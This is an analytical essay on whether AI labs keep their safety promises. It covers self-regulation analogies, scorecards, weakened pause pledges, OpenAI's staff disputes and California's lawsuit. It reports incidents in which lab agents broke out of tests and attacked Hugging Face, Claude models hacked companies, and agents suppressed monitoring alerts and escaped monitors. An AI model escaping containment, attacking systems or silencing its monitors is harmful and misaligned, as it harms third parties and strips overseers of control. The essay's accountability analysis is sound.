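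People have also disagreed about how closely a regulator should work with an industry body. The US Congress's auditing office examined the relationship between the NRC and INPO (GAO, 1991) at the request of two congressmen, who had accepted that INPO's evaluations could be useful to the NRC if it used them properly. The two organisations remain close, and together they prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) on nuclear safety. This cooperation gives the regulator access to expertise, but can tempt it to leave more of the checking to the industry. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues in *Why NRC Nuclear Safety Inspections are Necessary* that replacing the agency's engineering inspections with companies' own assessments would put the public at risk.

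### When firms police themselves

The US Environmental Protection Agency offers lower penalties to companies that look for their own violations and report them. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) examined how this policy worked for plants covered by the Clean Air Act. On average, plants that committed to police themselves went on to have fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. But there was clear evidence of improvement only among plants that already had clean records, not among those with a history of violations.

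Outsiders learn little about firms from their membership in many voluntary programmes. A signal can distinguish good firms from bad ones only if imitating it isn't worthwhile for the bad ones. Governments that want more companies to take part make joining easy and offer favourable publicity, which also makes membership less informative. A firm risks more by reporting its own violations than by signing a pledge, because the report alerts the regulator to them. Regulators responded sensibly in this case, inspecting self-policing plants with clean records less often but not significantly reducing their scrutiny of those with poor records.

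In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel used data from 1993 to 2003 to study when plants follow through on a commitment to police themselves. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators were closely watching both them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through.

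Regular inspection and a specific threat affect firms differently, so the findings on surveillance and threats need not conflict. If inspectors visit every firm, a conscientious manager can argue for spending on compliance without seeming to put the company at a disadvantage. A firm that promises to police itself under threat from a regulator may only want the threat to go away. Short and Toffel concluded that self-policing can draw on a firm's willingness to obey the law, but cannot replace enforcement.

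### How AI labs compare

AI safety frameworks resemble the early version of Responsible Care because each company sets its own targets and largely judges its own progress. Critics can check the safeguards named in a framework more easily than they can check "ongoing reduction". But the lab usually chooses the test that determines whether a model needs those safeguards, and it can rewrite the framework later.

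King and Lenox's study would be very hard to repeat with AI labs, because labs do not publish a standard yearly measure of danger comparable to a chemical plant's toxic releases, and researchers have not agreed on what such a measure would be. Better safety results across the industry would not show that the frameworks caused them, just as the fall in chemical pollution did not show that Responsible Care worked. Joining an industry pledge is also poor evidence of a lab's intentions, since a careless lab may need the good publicity more.

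The difference between accidents and pollution probably has a parallel in AI. A lab suffers directly if someone steals its model weights or its chatbot reveals a customer's data, so it has its own reasons to keep promises about security and reliability. Holding back a profitable model to protect strangers is more like cutting unregulated pollution, because the lab gives up the profit and other people receive most of the benefit. A catastrophe would hurt the lab too, but that danger may seem remote to managers who could lose customers within weeks. Promises to delay or withhold a model therefore need more outside enforcement than promises to keep it secure.

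The leading labs are few enough to inspect one another, as nuclear companies do. Anthropic and OpenAI took a small step in that direction in 2025, when they tested some of each other's models and published the results. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had already founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share research and good practice, but they gave it no power to grade or punish its members. If it tried to punish them, it might run into the same antitrust problem as the chemical association.

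Competition is the main obstacle to a stronger arrangement. Labs want the same customers and researchers, and showing a rival how a model works could give away commercial secrets. They do share some risk, because a disaster at one lab could lead to strict rules for all. But they do not insure one another, and a lab might gain customers from a rival's accident, which an electricity company with its own territory could not expect.

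A regulator could make up for some of this. Laws based on the labs' own frameworks give officials a standard to enforce, but the nuclear case suggests that officials would also need to inspect labs regularly and be able to stop a dangerous activity. Some labs now let in outside assessors, whose findings will matter more if someone has the power to act on them. Short and Toffel's evidence suggests that inspections should also cover a lab's competitors, and that officials should be slow to relax inspections for a lab that has broken earlier promises to check itself.

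## How well have AI labs kept their promises?

No official body checks whether companies keep the White House commitments, so outsiders have had to rely on what the companies publish. Several groups have used these documents to score each company. The scores show which companies have published evidence of keeping a promise, not necessarily which ones have kept it.

### The White House commitments

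Wang and colleagues broke the eight White House commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from them. One indicator, for example, is whether the company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company got a point if its own public documents showed that it had met the indicator, and nothing otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, using documents available by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

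The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest, with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. This gap may be because the members take safety more seriously or because they have more staff to write about it.

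Every company described what its models can do, as promised, but companies selling a product would do that anyway. Scores for labelling AI-generated sound and images averaged 92%, partly because companies without models that generate either got full marks by default. The eight companies with such models averaged 84%, still the best result on any commitment.

Companies scored lowest on securing their model weights. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% and 23%, because its text lists the software company Palantir among eleven companies with no points, while its results table gives Palantir full marks. Either way, most companies had published nothing to show that they protect their weights as promised.

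A zero counts more against a company that had no reason to keep quiet. Companies might not say how they guard their weights because the details could help a thief. But hiding a reward for people who report flaws would be pointless, since nobody can claim a reward they haven't heard of. Half the companies scored zero on the reward commitment too, and the average was 34%. Those scores are much better evidence that companies had not done what they promised than the zeros for guarding weights.

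The scoring could also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when the company was doing something else that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. Companies judged themselves even more generously. Meta said that publishing material about its models met its promise to share information with other companies and governments. The researchers rejected this because they counted only information that was not already public.

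### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework before the French summit in February 2025 is easier to check, because anyone can see whether a company has a framework on its website. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counts twenty signatories in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, sixteen from the summit and four that joined later. Twelve have published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that have not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM published a summary of its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

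When the deadline passed, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original sixteen had missed at least one part of what they promised. In June 2026, more than two years after the summit, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had not published a framework. Z.ai said it had an internal plan for controlling very advanced AI, but had not published it because the field was moving fast and the solutions were uncertain.

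A lab can keep its promise to publish a safety framework even if the framework is weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice from the twelve frameworks on every criterion would have scored 54%. The researchers deliberately set a high standard, and they say low scores may be natural in such a young field.

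The researchers gave fewer marks for "we may consider" than for "we will", so their scores reward a firm promise whether or not the company keeps it. They acknowledge that this could overrate a company with detailed commitments and poor follow-through. They scored the version of Anthropic's framework that preceded the February 2026 rewrite. SaferAI, the non-profit they worked for, helped write the framework of G42, a firm in the United Arab Emirates that came third.

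### What the scores measure

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas, from testing for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. It also surveyed the companies, and five responded. Seven outside experts, at least one of whom runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation, then graded the companies in the areas they knew. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades.

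Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ for preparing for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

| Company | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Content of safety framework | Overall safety grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
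| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | None published | F |

The three rankings are similar, but they are not independent evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI keep their promises. The institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, and all three rankings depend heavily on what companies disclose. One of the institute's 37 indicators is whether a company answered its survey. Another is whether the company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, which has nothing to do with keeping a promise.

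If one lab kept nine of its ten promises but published proof of only four, and another kept five of ten and published proof of all five, a score based on public documents would rank the less reliable lab higher. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. Wang and colleagues excluded leaks and journalism, so a company that lied convincingly in its own documents would still have received credit.

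A lab's silence about whether it kept a promise is some evidence that it didn't, because a lab usually gains by showing that it kept its word. But finding out whether the lab broke the promise requires comparing the promise's wording with what the lab did.

### Google's late safety report

Google had promised the White House that it would publish a report on every significant new model, covering its safety tests. In Seoul it promised to assess risks before deployment and to explain what part, if any, outsiders played. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, but published no safety report with it. Fortune (2025) reported two weeks later that this appeared to break both sets of promises.

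Google published a model card, a short document on a model's abilities and tests, on 16 April. According to a timeline compiled by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, the card did not mention outside testers until Google revised it on 28 April, and the revised version did not name them. Fortune (2025) reported that a longer report appeared in late June and that British lawmakers had accused Google of a breach of trust in a letter.

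Sixty lawmakers signed the letter, which PauseAI organised. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was "fulfilling our public commitments" and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. However, the company also said it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after the March release.

Google can argue that it kept to the wording of its commitments. The White House text did not say when a report had to appear, and Google had labelled the March version experimental. The Seoul text required companies to explain outsiders' involvement, but not to involve any. PauseAI itself accused Google of violating the "spirit" of the promise to assess risks. But the first report came out three weeks after the public began using the model, and a safety report is of little use to people deciding whether to rely on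 a model if they have already started.

The delay is only modest evidence against Google's sincerity, and it was not unusual that spring. Meta's model card for Llama 4 gave about as little detail, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model".

A year later, Google voluntarily disclosed a smaller gap between the model it tested and the one it released. It told the Future of Life Institute that it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests, and that the model card had not mentioned them. The same kind of gap caused trouble for Meta over Llama 4's ranking, although Google's admission makes deliberate concealment less likely.

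### xAI's missed deadline

Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and set itself a deadline of 10 May for the final version. The Midas Project noticed that xAI had missed the deadline, and Wiggers (2025) reported this in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*. The final framework is dated 20 August, more than three months late.

Meanwhile, in July, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised to share evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues also found that the final framework dropped specific capability thresholds that were in the draft, and that Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack skills. The draft was not yet company policy, so removing a threshold from it did not break a promise. But a company that drops a limit after its own model has passed it needs to explain why, because limits don't constrain a company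 that changes them whenever a model reaches them. The missed deadline alone would be much weaker evidence.

xAI did better on a different promise. In February and May 2025, unauthorised changes to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot, led it to censor political content and then to make racially charged statements. xAI responded by publishing the prompts and promising to keep them up to date. Of the nine companies in the index, only xAI and Anthropic publish theirs. By June 2026, however, xAI had not updated its collection since the previous December. Outsiders can't tell whether the prompts had stayed the same or xAI had stopped publishing the changes.

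### How Meta and Google softened their pledges to stop

Meta's first safety framework told the company to stop development if a model reached its "critical" risk threshold, and not to release a model that reached its "high" threshold. In the second version, dated 7 April 2026, Meta replaced these instructions with "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations". Google dropped a similar commitment in stages. The first version of its framework said that in some circumstances "we would put on hold further deployment or development". The second said only that the response "may involve" doing so, and versions 3.0 and 3.1 contain no such commitment. OpenAI and Anthropic have also loosened their pledges to pause.

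These changes show how a company can report accurately on its own compliance and still mislead. In its survey answers, Google said it had fully implemented every policy in its current framework, and Meta said it had implemented most of its own. Both answers could be accurate, because neither framework still contains the promise that was hardest to keep. The Future of Life Institute's own summary lists Google's implementation as "in progress", which suggests that people reading the same survey can disagree about what full implementation means.

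Google and Meta both signed the Seoul pledge to halt intolerably dangerous models. The pledge remains in an international document, but the companies no longer explain in their working policies how they would carry it out. Stelling and colleagues argue that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a weakening. The companies may have come to see a pause as futile because their rivals would not join it, but that would not change the practical effect on anyone relying on the pledge.

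Meta's new framework adds a promise to publish a preparedness report on each major release, covering its tests, safeguards and reasons for going ahead. Meta has published one for Muse Spark, its main model in the 2026 index. It also promised a document describing how it intends its models to behave, but had not published it by June, two months later.

### Promises that labs have kept

Twelve companies published safety frameworks that they had promised when no general law required them. By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to test their models, and they were the only two companies credited with sharing non-public information with the government. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI got full marks for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Anthropic has published the system prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024 and logs the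 changes, but it leaves out the descriptions of the tools available to the model.

Most of these promises require little sacrifice. A better test came in 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model could find and exploit thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. Anthropic judged it too dangerous to release without tight restrictions, and the public got a successor with safeguards, Fable 5, only in June. Safety frameworks are supposed to produce this kind of decision. Describing a model as too powerful for general release is also good publicity, so the decision is imperfect evidence of self-denial, but an insincere lab would have had more reason to sell the model at once.

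### Models used inside the labs

Labs use their newest models internally before releasing them, and never release some of them. At a briefing on 29 September 2026, Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI said that such models "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Chan thought this may have contributed to some recent incidents, though he did not point to a specific one.

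OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards in the test during which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said that the Claude models that hacked three companies during tests had been running without the monitoring and automatic filters used on public versions. These admissions concern particular tests, so they do not establish how labs run their models in everyday work.

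A lab has a good reason to switch off filters and refusals during a test. If a model refuses every dangerous request, testers can't find out what it could do for someone who got past the refusals. But this doesn't explain why a lab would stop monitoring the model. Monitoring can also fail, as OpenAI's own report showed when it described how the company's monitoring didn't flag the agents' behaviour.

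The labs' promises to governments include little about safeguards on internal use. In the White House text, companies promised to have independent experts attack models before "all major public releases", and to publish reports on the models they released. For unreleased models, they mainly promised to protect the weights from theft. The Seoul text was broader. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes its signatories' promise to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle", including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. That wording can cover a model that only employees use, but it does not oblige a lab to apply the same safeguards to employees as to customers.

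Some of the labs' own frameworks go further:

- OpenAI requires safeguards against a model pursuing its own aims before large-scale internal use, once the model is highly capable at cyberattacks.
- Anthropic has promised to log all critical AI development work and search the logs for problems, once AI can automate research in key areas. It presents stricter internal controls only as recommendations for the whole industry.
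- Google DeepMind says it will add safeguards if its own assessment finds the risk from internal use unacceptable.
- Meta has promised regular assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, with summaries for the authorities "as appropriate".

It is hard to say whether the incidents broke any of these promises. OpenAI's rule, for instance, covers large-scale internal use, and the company could argue that a test doesn't count. OpenAI may therefore have kept its promise even though the danger the rule was meant to prevent still occurred.

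A promise to test a model before public release also leaves a gap, because a lab can keep it while its staff, and the AI agents working for them, use the model for weeks before any outsider has finished examining it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that many of its own teams were already using its model before outside testers finished their work.

California now requires large developers to publish frameworks that cover internal use, and can fine them up to $1 million for violating their own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that the law is still unclear about what would count as a violation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Auditors with access to a lab's internal records could check which safeguards were running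 on a given day, information that model cards don't provide.

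## What did OpenAI's disputes with its own safety staff show?

Much of what the public knows about how OpenAI treats its promises comes from people who worked there. Their accusations concern both broken safety commitments and the company's treatment of staff who might report a breach. The accusations about staff treatment affect how far outsiders can believe anything a lab says about its own conduct.

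### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, when OpenAI pledged 20% of its secured computing power, it also set up a team called Superalignment under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people.

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never received anything close to the 20% share of computing power OpenAI had promised it, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

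Sam Altman replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do. When five US senators asked that summer whether OpenAI would honour the pledge, the company answered that the pledge had always covered safety work across the whole company, not one team. OpenAI's original announcement partly supports this reading, since the company wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI also described the new team's work as additional to existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. If that existing work counts, OpenAI could meet much of the pledge with computing power it would have used anyway.

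A numerical pledge is easier to check only if someone publishes the relevant figures. OpenAI did not disclose how much computing power it had in July 2023 or how much the team received. The announcement also did not say how the company would spread the 20% over four years, so OpenAI could argue that it had not yet missed a deadline. But if Fortune's sources were right, OpenAI let the public believe the team had a level of support that the company's leaders were refusing to provide. That would mean OpenAI either concealed a breach of the pledge or weakened it without telling the public. Rivals' progress might explain why the chips went to products, but not why OpenAI didn't disclose it.

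### Equity in exchange for silence

In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. People who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign. He said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

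Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in the documents, and that he hadn't known about it. Vox then published company papers from 2023 that carried his signature and gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity. He may still not have known about the provision, since executives sign papers they haven't read closely. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the ban on criticism.

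OpenAI's agreements with departing staff did not break a specific safety commitment. Nearly every technology company makes staff keep trade secrets, so an ordinary confidentiality agreement is hardly evidence of wrongdoing. But a lifelong ban on criticism, backed by a threat to take away pay already earned, is much less common and harder to justify by the need to protect secrets. OpenAI's retreat from these terms counts in its favour, but because it came after they were exposed, it is little evidence of how the company behaves without public scrutiny.

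The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about other OpenAI agreements, which they said could discourage staff from taking concerns to regulators. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, called the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High level if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and the Critical level if it could open up unprecedented new ones. OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before it releases a model at either level, and also during development if the model is Critical.

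The same version added a clause allowing OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

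OpenAI announced this change, which weakened its commitment by making it depend on how rivals behave. A reasonable argument for the change is that if a rival has already released a model that can help someone make a weapon, OpenAI prevents little extra harm by withholding a similar one. But OpenAI itself decides whether the rival's system is dangerous, whether its safeguards are comparable and how much risk an adjustment would add. If every lab adopted the same clause, each would need to be only slightly more careful than the least careful developer.

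OpenAI promised to announce any adjustment under the clause, which helps outsiders because using it in secret would be a clear breach. The company was less open about a smaller change in the same document. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that it had cut back its requirement to test fine-tuned models (models given further training for a particular use) and had left this out of its list of changes. The omission could have been an oversight, but readers who relied on the list would not have known about the change.

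### Two alleged breaches of California law

SB 53, the California law that requires large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks, took effect in January 2026. The Midas Project has twice accused OpenAI of breaking it.

The first accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It was the first model OpenAI rated High for its ability to help with cyberattacks. The watchdog said this rating required OpenAI to have safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

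OpenAI called its framework's wording "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. According to OpenAI, neither its tests nor its internal safety advisers had found this ability. But it admitted it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

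OpenAI published its interpretation in the safety report released with the model, so this was probably not a concealed breach. But it decided what the rule meant after it knew what the stricter reading would require. Observers should expect it to do the same with other vague clauses, and should give those clauses less weight when they could block or delay a release.

The second accusation is easier to check. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, its Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with the law. In it, the company promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the safety reports for the three major releases since then: a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

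OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit the regulations. It had tested the models under the Preparedness Framework, so for some categories the missing tiers might be little more than a gap in documentation. Loss of control is a more serious omission because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for it. OpenAI released one of the three models in July, around the time its agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, and another in September.

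Neither accusation has led to a publicly announced finding or fine. After the first, the California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. The state's later lawsuit against OpenAI relies on other laws. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply to the Hugging Face attack. Both accusations remain allegations by a watchdog group, although anyone can compare the promised tiers with the published reports.

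### The slowdown in August 2026

The best evidence in OpenAI's favour comes from the weeks after that attack. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 7 August the company said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then in development, had Critical cyberattack abilities, and that the company was pausing some of the work.

OpenAI went further on 18 August, when it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The largest planned run was still on hold, as Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reported, while smaller runs continued. OpenAI gave two reasons, the attack and preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold. It had not yet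 rated Astra Critical, but had done so by the time it released the model in September.

In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 刘 (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its new monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Altman said the pause in training would delay later releases, though not the next one. Investors were already disappointed because OpenAI had taken in $6.7 billion in the second quarter, while Anthropic had taken in more than $11.5 billion. A lab that cared only about growth would have had good reason to keep training.

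The same article reports a sceptical view that labs might start citing safety to explain training runs that were going badly. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a pause was made for safety or because training was going badly, and they have to take OpenAI's word that its new safeguards passed their tests. The company was also under unusual pressure after a public disaster. The pause should therefore make people more confident that OpenAI is sincere, but less so than a pause that nobody was demanding.

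OpenAI also planned to release Astra to the public but let only selected testers use its full cybersecurity abilities, Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*. In late August, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed before the law passed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. A request for stricter law is better evidence than another voluntary pledge, because if the request succeeds, the company can't later rewrite the rule by itself.

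### Three dismissals

OpenAI had also brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the first press accounts, summarised in Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026), the three might have passed sensitive material to an outside safety organisation.

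OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about why it fired them, and ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not describe what the researchers had done.

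Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

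Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a confidentiality rule while doing what they thought their jobs required. It is unclear what they shared, whether anyone had approved it, and whether OpenAI has dismissed people for sharing similar material with a supplier or a customer. Without those facts, the dismissals are weak evidence of bad faith. A sincere lab also has to punish leaks, since details of how a model escaped a test could help an attacker, and it may have legal reasons to say little about former staff.

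The case is more troubling than an ordinary leak to a competitor or a newspaper because OpenAI itself had asked METR to investigate. If employees can't tell what they may say to an investigator their employer has invited, they are safest saying as little as possible, and the investigator's report will be worse as a result.

The researchers sent their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They wrote that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had left former colleagues "afraid to speak", and they urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside it. This fear could be real even if OpenAI's account of the dismissals is correct, because the remaining staff may not know what conduct could get them dismissed. OpenAI has not explained this publicly.

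### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. It also alleges that OpenAI told the public its tests were strictly controlled while failing to follow its own internal policies. Bonta wants a court to order changes and make the company give up any profits from these practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

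According to the complaint, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. If staff missed the signs, that was a competence violation, and better monitoring might prevent another. But if managers saw the signs and kept assuring the public that everything was under control, that was an integrity violation, and OpenAI's other assurances deserve much less belief. The state may be able to win parts of its case without proving which happened, so even a judgment against OpenAI might not settle the question.

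OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. This offers some defence of OpenAI's character, because a failure common to all the labs is weak evidence that one of them is unusually careless. But it does not address the allegation that OpenAI's statements about its safeguards were misleading, since a company can describe its own precautions falsely even when its rivals have the same technical problem.

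OpenAI and the state also disagree about how open the company has been. OpenAI says it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" since the attack, including technical reports and an independent report. In October it disclosed that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, which a secretive company might not have admitted. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. It also says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. No court has ruled on these claims.

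### Why silence inside a lab matters

Employees are often the only people who can know that a lab skipped tests, ignored warnings or failed to deliver resources. Outsiders can discover some breaches without employees' help. The Midas Project found the missing risk tiers by reading published documents, and OpenAI says it learned of its agents' attack from Hugging Face, the victim. But a victim can report a failure only once the harm has begun, and readers can't tell from a published document whether a test it describes took place.

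Suppose a lab conceals a breach that ten employees know about, and each independently has a 20% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If fear of losing their jobs or equity cuts each person's chance to 2%, the chance that anyone reports it falls to about 18%. A manager who wanted to hide a breach would then have much less reason not to.

Fear also makes employees' silence weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. If an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that the lab is hiding such a breach, and no employee reports one, that estimate should fall to about 4% when staff feel free to speak, but only to about 26% when they are afraid. The discovery of OpenAI's exit agreements therefore made its former employees' earlier silence weaker evidence, even on subjects unrelated to the agreements.

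Whether employees speak up depends partly on what happens to their colleagues. Someone who raises a concern without being punished may encourage others, but a single dismissal can frighten a whole department, including people who misunderstand the reason for it. Insiders can also be wrong. Former staff may have a grievance, and a researcher who lost an argument over resources may not know what other teams were getting. Their reports are most useful when someone with access to the company's records can check them.

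Law can supply part of that access, but enforcing it also depends on insiders. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify what companies say. Officials will struggle to verify a claim if nobody tells them which records to ask for. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of whistleblowers the law protects, so an employee may have to work out whether it covers them before deciding to speak.

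A lab can protect its secrets without creating this problem if its rules restrict only particular information, such as model weights or unpatched security flaws, and leave staff free to criticise its conduct and answer investigators' questions. OpenAI withdrew its ban on criticism in 2024. It could reduce the uncertainty left by the 2026 dismissals by publishing its rules on what employees may tell METR. It could do so without revealing anything about the three people it dismissed.

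## What did dropping the pause pledge do to Anthropic's credibility?

While the accusations against OpenAI mostly concern conduct that outsiders couldn't see, Anthropic made its most disputed retreat in public. On 24 February 2026, it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, dropping the pledge to pause, and published its reasons. People who have read both versions largely agree about what changed, but disagree about how firmly the old pledge bound the company, and so about how much its removal should count against Anthropic's other promises.

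### The pledge and its escape clause

The first version of the policy, from September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes the central promise: "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". This applied whenever Anthropic's ability to build models exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

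Williams and Freund compare the exceptions in the first two versions. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Its example was "a clearly bad actor" scaling up so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. A competitor that was slightly ahead or slightly careless would not have qualified.

The exception in the second version, from October 2024, was much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, it would admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. An ordinary rival could meet these conditions, so the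 pledge to pause now depended on how other leading labs behaved.

Anthropic continued to describe the policy in absolute terms. The introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls it "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

### Smaller changes before Claude Opus 4

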